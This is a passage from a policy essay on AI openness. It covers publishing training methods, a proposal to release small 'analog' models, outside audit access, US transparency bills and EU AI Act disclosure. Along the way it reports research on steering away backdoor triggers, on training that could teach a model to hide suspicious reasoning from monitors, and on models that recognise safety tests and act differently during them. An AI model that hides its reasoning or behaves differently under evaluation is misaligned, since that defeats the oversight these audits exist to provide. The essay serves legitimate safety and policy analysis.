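| Amodei | 4 times | $25 million | $6 million |
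| MIRI, low | 16 times | $6 million | $400,000 |
| MIRI, high | 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of computing inefficiently, making later models look like a great advance. The lower estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

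These figures describe progress from all causes, so they don't isolate the effect of publication. Suppose a leading company finds a method that cuts the cost of a dangerous ability from $100 million to $33 million, and another group has $40 million to spend. If the company publishes the method, the group can afford the ability immediately. If the company keeps it secret and the cost to everyone else falls to a third over the year, the group has to wait about ten months. Publication therefore brings the danger forward by about ten months, or less if rivals would have discovered the method sooner.

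Epoch AI also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, requiring companies to publish their training data would pass more of a leader's advantage to competitors than requiring them to describe their algorithms. R1 fits this fairly well, because Hugging Face had the method from the beginning and still had to build its own data.

### How well the replies stand up

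People who favour disclosure reply that rivals will discover the methods anyway, and DeepSeek's history supports them. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, but DeepSeek produced a comparable model in about four months. The main idea was also already public when R1 appeared. DeepSeek had published its group-comparison technique in 2024, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 work by Lambert and colleagues that also trained models on answers a computer could verify.

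However, it is impossible to count the secrets that nobody has rediscovered, and R1's method is simple enough that strong laboratories were likely to find it. DeepSeek was also behind OpenAI, so publishing the method gave OpenAI little it lacked and mostly helped groups behind DeepSeek. A mandate would make the leaders publish methods that nobody else has yet. The R1 case therefore shows that secrecy may delay a close rival by only months, but it probably understates how much rivals would gain from the first publication of a new method.

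Another reply is that employees take methods with them when they change jobs. This is plausible, but DeepSeek's paper contains only a hint of it. At least four contributors are marked as having left the team, with no information about where they went or what they shared. Publication also spreads a method more widely, since someone who changes jobs usually takes their knowledge to one new employer.

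Computing power does remain the real limit for small groups, so a terrorist group with a few chips would get little from a frontier company's training secrets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale. An earlier estimate put algorithmic progress at 22,000-fold over ten years, but the gain could be only about 20-fold for a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, less than chips improved over the same period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency at a small fixed budget doubles about every 13 months, rather than every eight.

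But the same finding strengthens the racing argument. If methods are most valuable to those with the most computing, publication mainly helps other large companies and governments, the competitors most able to hurry the leader. Computing is also less of a barrier when strong base models are free to download. A group that had to train its own base model would have paid roughly $6.3 million to follow DeepSeek's whole process, but one that downloaded DeepSeek's base model could do the rest for about $300,000. A law that made companies publish both weights and methods would give rivals both at once.

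The best reply is that outsiders can't check safety claims about methods they can't see. OpenAI reported that o1-preview responded safely to 93.4% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, against 71.4% for GPT-4o, and attributed part of this to teaching the model to reason about safety rules. Outsiders could test the model's answers, but could not tell whether that training had made them safer. OpenAI also wrote that it must not train a model's hidden reasoning to comply with its policies, because this would make the reasoning less useful for spotting bad intentions. Outsiders could not verify that OpenAI had avoided doing so.

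Such a check of DeepSeek's paper reveals a possible problem with monitoring R1. In the final stage of training, the reward for harmlessness covered the model's reasoning as well as its answers. If OpenAI's argument is right, this could teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, so anyone who monitors R1 by reading its reasoning has reason to be cautious. The researchers also reported that when they trained for too long on the helpfulness reward, the model earned higher rewards but got worse at programming. They therefore limited the rewards for general tasks to the last 400 rounds. Publishing this failure has a safety benefit because other developers can learn from it.

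Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said that without this kind of sharing "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not". In *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so others could verify and improve its algorithms. But people who fear a race worry about such improvements, and verification does not always require publication. DeepSeek gave the journal's reviewers its fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, and the reviewers asked its researchers whether R1 had copied OpenAI's models. A law could give independent reviewers the same access to a frontier company's methods and let them publish their conclusions about safety without revealing the methods to competitors.

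## A proposal to require the release of small versions of frontier models

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four researchers at the AI company Martian, proposes a law requiring any company that releases a frontier model to also release a much smaller version of it, called an analog model. The original could stay closed. The researchers hope this would let outsiders study something close to the real model without getting its full abilities.

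### What companies would have to publish

The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights as the original. The company would train it on the same data, with the same objectives and a similar architecture, and use distillation to make it behave more like the original. The company would publish the analog's weights under a permissive licence one to three months after launching the original. It would also have to describe the architecture and training data, and provide training scripts or equivalent documentation. These disclosures would also reveal some training details of the original.

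For a model the size of Kimi K3, the limits would be:

smallest analog = 0.005 × 2.8 trillion = 14 billion weights

largest analog = 0.05 × 2.8 trillion = 140 billion weights

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would fit near the top of this range. The range is wide partly to protect company secrets. From a 14-billion-weight analog, a rival could infer only that the original had between 280 billion and 2.8 trillion weights.

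Release would be voluntary in the first year and compulsory after that. Regulators could fine a company that refused, or temporarily stop it from launching new models. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest the US could enforce the rule through its Export Control Reform Act. The act seems poorly suited to this, because it is mainly for restricting transfers of technology, not for ordering companies to publish it. Companies would have to check whether each analog could be misused before releasing it, but the proposal has no rule for an analog that fails the check.

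The proposal's estimated cost for an 8-billion-weight analog is $92,759, of which $70,053 is for the main training and most of the rest is for distillation and safety training. This is much too low for the proposed release. Eight billion weights is below the minimum for a model as large as Kimi K3. The estimate also includes only 5,700 chip-hours for the main training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their top speed, 5,700 hours would be enough for about 170 billion tokens. Recent large models have trained on around 15 trillion, so the analog would be trained on about 1% of the data it is supposed to share with the original.

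Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. That would cost about $26 million at the hourly price Upadhyay and colleagues assume, or $4 million at the price DeepSeek assumed for R1. Both sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier model, so expense is not a strong reason to reject the proposal.

### Do findings from small models apply to large ones?

The mandate would do little for safety unless what researchers learned from the analog was usually true of the original. The main evidence comes from experiments with steering vectors. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers compare the activations when a model does and doesn't show some behaviour, such as refusing a request. The difference gives them a steering vector, which they can add to the activations to strengthen the behaviour or subtract to weaken it.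 Larger models usually have longer lists, so moving a vector *v* from a small model to a large one requires a map *A* between the two:

new activations = old activations + α × *A* × *v*

Here α sets the strength of the change.

Narmeen Oozeer, who co-wrote the proposal with three others, led the first experiment it cites, on models with a hidden trigger that made them misbehave. Her team learned a steering vector on a model with 0.5 billion weights and moved it to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%, within two percentage points of what the larger models' own vectors achieved.

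In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), Lee, Weber and colleagues took vectors for seven behaviours, including flattery and willingness to accept correction, from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights and used them to steer one with 8 billion. In most cases the effects were similar to those of the larger model's own vectors.

Upadhyay and colleagues overstate how general this is when they write that models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights arrange words internally in almost the same way. Lee and colleagues qualified that finding with "(Usually)" in their heading. In the larger Llama models, it held for the part of the network that produces words but not for the part that takes them as input, and Google's Gemma 2 models showed little similarity to one another.

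In *PRISM*, a later study with larger models, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) moved vectors linked to harmful actions by AI agents from models with 8 or 9 billion weights to related models with up to 70 billion. The vectors greatly changed how some of the larger models behaved, but had only a slight effect on others.

| Comparison | Small model (weights) | Large model (weights) | How many times larger |
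|---|---|---|---|
| Oozeer's hidden trigger | 0.5 billion | 1.5 and 3 billion | 3 and 6 |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama 3 | 1 and 3 billion | 8 billion | 8 and 2.7 |
| Bonás and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 70 billion | 9 |
| Largest permitted analog of Kimi K3 | 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 20 |
| Smallest permitted analog of Kimi K3 | 14 billion | 2.8 trillion | 200 |

None of these experiments tests a size gap as large as the smallest one the mandate would allow, and the largest model tested is a fortieth of the size of Kimi K3. The findings may still hold over larger gaps. Some research suggests that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, and an analog should resemble its original more than two unrelated models resemble each other. Meta made its 1-billion and 3-billion Llama models partly by shrinking and distilling larger ones, so Lee and colleagues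 tested something quite close to an analog. But going from a size ratio of 9 to one of 200 is a large extrapolation.

The choice of behaviours to test is a bigger problem than size. Lee and colleagues measured most of them with two-choice questions, such as whether to take a million dollars today or a billion in a year. The behaviours that matter most for loss of control are more complicated, such as recognising a safety test and acting differently during it. A small model may not do this, and researchers can't find a steering vector for something a model doesn't do. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale and that research on transfer is still young. Elsewhere, however, they write that safety findings "reliably transfer".

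A further obstacle is that researchers need information from inside both models to work out the map. Bonás and colleagues also had to test each vector on the larger model to adjust its strength. Outsiders with only the analog could do neither. They could send the company a promising vector, but only the company could find out whether it worked. The analog would therefore be more useful for suggesting safety improvements than for checking a company's claims, because the original could behave badly even if the analog behaved well.

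### What the small model could do and reveal

Upadhyay and colleagues expect the size limit to keep analogs from being very dangerous or commercially valuable. R1 gives some reason to doubt this. DeepSeek distilled a model with 32 billion weights from R1's solutions, which would have been just small enough at 4.8% of R1's 671 billion weights. That model came within about seven points of R1 on the AIME. Small models probably lose more on tasks that need obscure knowledge or many hours of work, and it is unclear how much of the hacking ability of a model like GPT-6 Astra would remain in a version a twentieth of its size.

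The marginal risk would probably be low at present, because anyone can already download K3.1 Pro. But an analog would need much less hardware. The rule about identical data would also stop a company from filtering dangerous biology out of the public version alone. The authors suggest output filters as a protection, but users could remove them.

If safety findings carry over from the analog to the original, weaknesses probably do too. Some prompts developed on open models already work on closed ones, and a small version of the target would be better to practise on. The mandate could help attackers directly, because they only have to type the finished prompt into the closed model. Defenders would need the company's cooperation to use a finding such as a steering vector, which has to be applied inside the model. The delay of one to three months would not help much, because attackers could start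 looking for weaknesses as soon as the analog came out.

The requirement would also help rivals. Upadhyay and colleagues say that companies could keep their training infrastructure and special algorithms secret. But scripts good enough to reproduce the analog would probably reveal some of the methods behind the original, and R1 shows how quickly others can use a published method. A free analog would also compete with the small, cheap versions of leading models that companies sell.

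The paper cites Meta's Llama as evidence of the benefits. More than 60 peer-reviewed studies have used versions of Llama for safety research, and according to the paper, Meta reported no measurable loss of revenue. But the Llama models it describes were not small copies of a stronger closed product, and Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it had less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

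Researchers who want weights also have more choice now. K3.1 Pro is more likely than a 14-billion-weight analog to behave like a frontier model. The analog's advantage is that it shares a specific company's data and methods with the original model. If a mistake in that data caused the original to develop a bad habit, the analog might well have developed it too.

### Which research needs the weights

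Some important safety research is impossible with black-box access, which only lets people put questions to a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) gives the example of an auditor testing whether a model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. The auditor can ask thousands of questions and find no sign of it, but might have asked the wrong ones. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can check whether they contain any detectable information about the user's politics. If they don't, that is much stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers.

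Access to a model's internals also lets auditors calculate which small changes to a prompt are most likely to break its safeguards, instead of guessing. They can fine-tune the model to see whether safety training has only hidden a dangerous ability rather than removed it. Asking a model to explain its answer is a poor substitute for examining its internals, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached the answer.

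Others defend black-box audits. A professional auditor replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that the paper was what happens when academics write about work done mostly outside universities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and says that it works on any kind of system, lets auditors repeat their questions easily, and shows how the system actually behaves.

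These arguments work well for audits of, say, hiring software, which doesn't change its behaviour because an auditor is using it, but they are weaker for frontier models. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adapt their answers. A black-box test for deception may therefore show only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

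However, most research on a model's internals doesn't require anyone to publish the weights. A company can keep them on its own servers and let researchers run their tools there. This table follows a longer one by Casper and colleagues:

| Research or audit work | Least access that would allow it |
|---|---|
| Standard tests and hand-written attacks | Questions and answers |
| Attacks guided by the probability of each possible word | Those probabilities |
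| Calculated attacks, study of activations, fine-tuning | Tools that run on the company's servers |
| Checks of training data and methods | The data, code and documents |
| Making and keeping an independent copy | The weights |

An independent copy lets researchers invent methods the company's tools don't support, repeat an old experiment after the company has withdrawn the model, and publish without fear of losing access. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, a study of what researchers need, found that the necessary access varies greatly between fields, which makes it hard to design one set of tools for everybody. Casper and colleagues also warn that a flexible interface can leak the weights, because some combinations of internal measurements would let a user reconstruct them.

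They describe one arrangement that would suit analogs well. Researchers develop tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them for the company to run on the real one. If an analog were the mock version, the company would try each finding on the original model, a step missing from the mandate. The company could also give the analog only to approved researchers, which would avoid most of the risks of publishing it.

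### How much access companies give researchers now

So far, structured access has depended mostly on what companies are willing to allow. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, limited information and days rather than weeks to work. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that access to model internals, source code and training data was "highly limited", though government institutes and a few non-profits have had more.

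Programmes open to a wider group of researchers offered less access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), Anthropic gave safety researchers $1,000 or more in free use of its models, and OpenAI sold fine-tuning for some of its models. Anthropic had also given one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the same access as an employee. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* argues that the gap in access between insiders and outsiders may grow. That would be a particular problem if companies kept their strongest models for internal use.

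A few organisations gained better access in late 2026. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October, as Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own safety training or that of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study training, tests and OpenAI's internal use of the models. This work would be impossible with an analog, or even with the original model's published weights, because it concerns what happens inside the company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*,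 by the non-profit Transluce, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

The terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised evaluators in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the four groups were good choices but that the programme did not fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo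 Research publicly describe the limits on its work, which will help readers judge how much its findings prove.

A law could make such access less dependent on goodwill. Casper and colleagues note that companies have strong reasons to limit what auditors see unless the law requires more, and that other industries have dealt with similar risks. Nuclear inspectors work on site, and financial auditors face legal duties of confidentiality and rules against conflicts of interest. Leaks would still be possible, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. But giving auditors access is much less likely to spread a model than publishing it, which is certain to. The main disadvantage is that someone has to choose who gets access, and a company or government could leave out its critics.

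### Open release in return for public money

Governments can also get open models by paying for them. Through its national AI model project, South Korea's government gives selected companies chips and other support and expects them to release the resulting models openly. The project began in 2025 with the aim of reaching at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. It is more open than most of the models described so far, because its makers published the training code and the means to rebuild the training data as well as the weights. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights and was well behind the frontier at release.

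For models like Apertus, this seems worthwhile. The public gets a model that researchers can study completely, and the marginal risk is low. The tradeoff would change if a publicly funded project reached the frontier. A government that had promised open release in advance would then need a way to withhold a model that failed its safety tests.

A funding condition binds only companies that accept the money, and the companies with the strongest models can buy their own chips. Upadhyay and colleagues would require those companies to release small versions of their frontier models. Like most proposals, theirs would not require releasing the frontier models themselves.

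## The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act: a US bill that exempts open-source models

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) would require companies to describe how they made and tested their most important models, unless a model was "fully open-source". Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced it in the US House of Representatives in March 2026 with Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Sara Jacobs. The bill would not require anyone to release a model. However, the exemption could encourage open release and leave the public with less safety information about models that nobody can withdraw after release.

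### Which models the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to any company or non-profit that offers a foundation model meeting at least one of four conditions. (A foundation model, in the bill, is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, usually with at least a billion weights.)

- It performs very well at tasks that could seriously threaten security, the economy, public health, consumers or civil rights, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
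- More than 10 million people use it each month, including through other companies' products.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
- Its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The numerical thresholds are high for open models. DeepSeek-R1 took about eight months to reach 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. If OpenAI's chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the compute threshold. The bill would therefore often cover such models only through its first condition, which has no number and would have to be interpreted. That condition fits open-weight models well, since anyone can modify them by fine-tuning.

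The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could change the thresholds later. The bill also lets it change the number of "monthly output instances" in the first condition, but that condition contains no such number, presumably because of a drafting mistake.

The disclosure rules cover models that a company provides to others, so they apparently would not cover a model the company used only internally. That is a significant gap for anyone worried about loss of control or concentrated power.

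### The eight kinds of information

The sponsors' main concern is harm to consumers. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), Beyer cites rejected loan applications and faulty medical decisions caused by biased models. The sponsors also want artists to be able to learn more about what companies train on. These two concerns help explain why the bill requires such varied information.

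| Required information | Would it help outsiders judge danger? | Would it help a rival build a model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary of where training data comes from, how the company collects it, and whether it keeps data from users | A little | Somewhat |
| 2. Broad description of the data's size and composition | A little | Somewhat |
| 3. Procedures for managing data | A little, if they cover filtering | Hardly |
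| 4. Intended uses, foreseen risks, past changes, release and data cutoff dates, and procedures for incidents | Yes | No |
| 5. Languages the model supports | No | No |
| 6. Efforts to follow a federal risk standard or a published specification of how the model should behave | Somewhat | No |
| 7. Test results, and precautions in twelve sensitive areas | Yes, more than any other item | Hardly |
| 8. Computing power used to train and run the model | Somewhat | A little |

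The seventh item is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. Its twelve areas include biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, as well as elections, education and housing. But companies could run the tests themselves, using standard benchmarks. The bill wouldn't require them to train a copy of a model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The twelve areas also don't include deception, resistance to oversight or any other sign that people might lose control of a model. The FTC could add these, because the list is a minimum.

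The fourth item would reveal which risks a company foresees and how it plans to handle incidents, but not necessarily which incidents have happened. The sixth would give outsiders something to compare the model's behaviour with. Both would help people hold a company to its promises without showing rivals how to build the model.

The first three items could show whether a company removed dangerous biology from its training data. They might also reveal a valuable source to competitors, though a summary of sources is much less useful to them than the data itself.

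A rival could learn more from the second and eighth items together than from either alone. Suppose a company disclosed that it had used 3 × 10²⁶ operations and 50 trillion tokens. Assuming six operations per weight per token, a rival could calculate that the model had about a trillion weights. The estimate would be rough, because many models use only some of their weights for each token and the computing total includes later training. Some companies keep the number of weights secret, but knowing it would not enable anyone to build the model.

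The eight items do not include the weights, code, architecture or training methods. The bill's official title refers to information about "training data and algorithms", but the list doesn't mention algorithms. Beyer told reporters, "We don't want them giving away their secret sauce", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The sponsors' announcement is less clear, since it lists "model training mechanisms" among the things companies would disclose. If the FTC followed the list closely, rivals would learn far less than they did from DeepSeek's paper, and the bill would do little to make the race closer.

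The bill might even make the race between AI companies safer. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, told Bloomberg Government that transparency encourages companies to "race to the top" on safety. That is plausible for test results, which customers and journalists can compare, but much less plausible for a list of languages.

### What the FTC would decide

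The FTC would have a year after the bill became law to write the rules, in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others. The rules would apply 90 days later, so companies might have no new duties for about 15 months. Models can improve a lot in that time. Moonshot took only about three months to get from Kimi K3 to the much stronger K3.1 Pro. The FTC would have to review the rules every year, which would help it keep up with new models.

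It would also decide how much detail is enough. The bill requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of data sources and a "broad description" of the data's composition, and a company could satisfy either phrase with one paragraph or fifty pages. The rules could let companies comply through the system cards and model cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) that many already publish. The bill might then add little new information, but it would make the reports easier to compare and make omitting a required item illegal.

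Companies would publish some information on their own websites and a central FTC site, but send personal data and anything that could compromise the model's cybersecurity only to the FTC. This would let the regulator see evidence that was too risky to publish. However, companies could redact information to protect their own security, public safety or national security, even in what they send to the FTC. A company could therefore withhold the details of a biological weapons test from the regulator. It would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction, but the bill provides no routine way for a government expert to see the redacted text.

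The bill does not list trade secrets as a reason for redaction, though California's safety law does. This would make it harder for companies to hide embarrassing results by calling them commercially sensitive. It would also leave companies with less protection if the FTC did ask about training methods.

The bill relies on the FTC's existing enforcement powers and creates no new penalties, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, told Bloomberg Government that companies may be wary of leaving the rules to the FTC while critics accuse it of becoming politicised. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, thought the bill was more about creating "further avenues for litigation" than about transparency. Copyright owners already suing AI companies would be interested in the data summaries.

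### What "fully open-source" could mean

A single sentence in the bill exempts a "fully open-source model" from all the FTC's rules under the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines eleven terms, including "minor" and "senior", but not "fully open-source model". *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that an earlier version of the bill, from 2023, mentioned a possible exemption for open-source models without defining them.

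A strict reading would require openness about code and data as well as weights, and only Switzerland's Apertus would clearly qualify among the open models discussed so far. Many companies use "open source" more loosely, for any model with downloadable weights and a reasonably generous licence. On that reading, gpt-oss and R1 would qualify, and perhaps the Kimi models too. The word "fully" favours the strict reading, but a company with a lot to gain could argue for the loose one. The FTC could settle the question in its rules, though the bill does not require it to.

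The exemption could also leave a gap when one company builds on another's model. Normally the second company would link to the first one's disclosures and report only its own significant changes. If the original model was exempt, there might be no disclosures to link to, and the bill does not specify whether the second company would have to report on everything.

### Would the exemption persuade companies to release models?

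Qiu and colleagues studied when rules like this change a company's decision. In their economic model, one firm, the generalist, owns a general-purpose AI model, and another, the specialist, fine-tunes it for a particular use. The two firms first bargain over how to split the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make the AI model, on a scale whose maximum, 1, means that everything is public and anyone may use it for anything. If the AI model falls short of the regulator's threshold for "open source", the generalist must pay a regulatory cost. Finally, the specialist decides how much to spend on improving the AI model.

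Opening the model loses the generalist some of its revenue and costs it money for documentation and release. In return it gains reputation and saves on hosting, because users run the model themselves. It keeps the model closed if:

p < θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here p is the regulatory cost of staying closed, θ is the openness threshold, α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after fine-tuning, δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, ε is the reputation gain and c is the running cost. For simplicity, revenue equals final performance.

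Take a strong model that fine-tuning hardly improves, with α₀ and α₁ both about 100. Let the generalist's share be 0.5, the reputation gain 0.1, the running cost 0.01 and the threshold only 0.2:

0.2 × (50 + 100 − 10 − 1) = 27.8

The generalist will keep its model closed unless staying closed costs more than about 28% of the model's total revenue. With a threshold of 1, the figure would be 139%, and a company facing a cost that high would withdraw the model rather than open it.

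If the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can leave both firms better off, because the specialist's improvements add a lot to a small amount of revenue. If the model is strong, a rule can at most move money from the generalist to the specialist. If the rule is too strict, the generalist either stays closed and pays the cost or leaves the market.

Under H.R. 8094, keeping a model closed would cost a company whatever it spends on preparing the disclosures. If that were $10 million a year for a model that earns $5 billion (both figures are invented), it would be 0.2% of revenue, far too little to persuade a leading company to give its model away. The exemption would mostly influence companies with weaker models, which have less to lose by releasing them. On the strict reading, it might also persuade a developer that already publishes weights to add its code and data.

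The exact numbers aren't very reliable. The formula assumes that opening a strong model completely costs about as much as the model earns, which is far too high if the developer only has to upload some files and write documentation. Removing that cost from the example lowers the 28% to about 8%, which is still 40 times the invented compliance cost. The economic model also leaves out competition between generalists, which could lead a company that is trying to catch up to be more open. It also omits safety risks, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Because it treats openness as a single number, it can't represent a developer that publishes its weights but not its safety tests.

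### The missing safety reports

That last case is the main problem with the exemption. Two American companies could have equally capable models, both good enough at hacking to worry the government. The company that keeps its model closed must publish its test results and the risks it foresees, even though it can still strengthen its safeguards later. The company that publishes everything needed to qualify as fully open-source doesn't have to report any tests, even though it can't withdraw the model if someone finds a danger. The exemption would excuse developers who were already going to release a model from reporting tests, even if it persuaded nobody else to release one.

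On the strict reading, there is a reasonable case for the exemption. The public would already have more than the first two items require, because outsiders could search the data itself instead of reading a summary. They could also run the safety tests themselves instead of trusting the company's. A university that publishes a model cannot control what others do with it and may have no lawyers to handle continuing duties. The sponsors' announcement does not explain the exemption, but it lists protecting "small deployers and researchers" among the bill's aims.

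This is a good reason to excuse open developers from summarising their data, but not from reporting what they know about a model's dangers. Outsiders can test an open model only after its release, too late for the results to prevent that release. Publishing the data and code also doesn't reveal which risks the developer foresaw or the results of its own tests. Most small projects would fall below the bill's numerical thresholds anyway, and the bill also offers small and new businesses guidance and a three-month grace period.

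Congress could define "open-source" strictly and exempt open models only from the data items. Their developers would still have to report risks and test results, ideally before release. This would add little work for a careful developer, which should already be running those tests. If Congress kept the exemption as it is, the harm would depend heavily on the definition. A strict definition would currently exempt mainly models well behind the frontier, while a loose one could exempt some of the most capable downloadable models.

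### The Senate bill and the state of both

On 24 September 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act. The bill would require AI companies to tell the public more about data, according to the opening of Lankford's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. Like the House bill, it has sponsors from both parties and would make the FTC responsible for enforcement.

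An earlier letter from the same four senators to AI companies suggests that safety matters more to them than to the House sponsors. According to the Office of Sen. Britt, they compared system cards to "nutrition labels" and wanted companies to keep monitoring their models and disclose new developments affecting security and users' safety. They argued that this would help independent evaluators assess a model's risks. If their bill enacts those priorities, it will be closer to the fourth and seventh items of H.R. 8094 than to the data summaries. Such reports would be especially valuable for open-weight models, so any exemption for those models would need the same scrutiny.

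Both bills face competing proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, file transparency reports before deployment and report serious safety incidents, according to a supporter quoted by Capitol Releases. These requirements are closer to what outsiders need to judge catastrophic risk than most of H.R. 8094. Two weeks before the Coons bill appeared, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were close to introducing an AI safety bill.

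H.R. 8094 gained a second Republican co-sponsor, Brian Fitzpatrick, a week after its introduction. But in June, LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* page still listed the bill's 26 March referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as its latest action. The Senate bill started six months later. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

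## The EU AI Act: training information for regulators and a summary for the public

The European Union already has rules like those Congress is considering. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models there to document how they trained those models. Most of this information goes to regulators in confidence, and the public gets a summary of the training data. DeepSeek described its training voluntarily, whereas the EU's experience shows how developers behave when the law requires disclosure.

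### Who receives what

Article 53 of the Act gives developers four duties. They must write technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on.

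Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the regulators' file, and Annex XII sets the minimum for what other companies receive. Developers can record the main information for both in the *Model Documentation Form*, part of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (European Commission, 2025). Boxes beside each item show who may see it. Companies that build on the model receive the items marked for them without having to ask, while the AI Office must make a request that states its legal basis and purpose and covers only what it strictly needs at the time.

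Suppose a company has trained a model on 26 trillion tokens of text. The text comes from websites the company crawled, the public Common Crawl collection, an archive licensed from a medical publisher, and the outputs of one of the company's older models. The company used a new kind of reinforcement learning, and the training took 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Who receives it | Data sources | Training method | Computing power |
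|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, on request | Types of source, about 300 words on how the company obtained and selected the data, and the figure of 26 trillion tokens | About 400 words on the stages and techniques, and 200 on the reasons for the main choices | 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations |
| National authorities, on request through the AI Office | The same descriptions, but "30 trillion tokens" | The same | "10²⁶ operations" |
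| Companies building on the model | Types of source, and about 300 words on how the company processed the data | Nothing | Nothing |
| The public | Names of the main public datasets and websites, and "more than 10 trillion tokens" | Almost nothing | Nothing |

The last row comes from the template in the Commission's July 2025 *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The company would have to name Common Crawl, because companies must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. It would also have to list the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. For the medical archive, it would only tick a box to show that it had licensed some text, without naming the publisher. It would not have to reveal how much of the data came from each source.

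The summary could reveal one aspect of the training method, distillation, because a company must name any model on the market that it used to generate training data for its own. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to publish a summary. DeepSeek should then have to state officially whether it generated training data with OpenAI's models, though not whether the web pages it collected contained those models' answers.

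### How much a rival could learn

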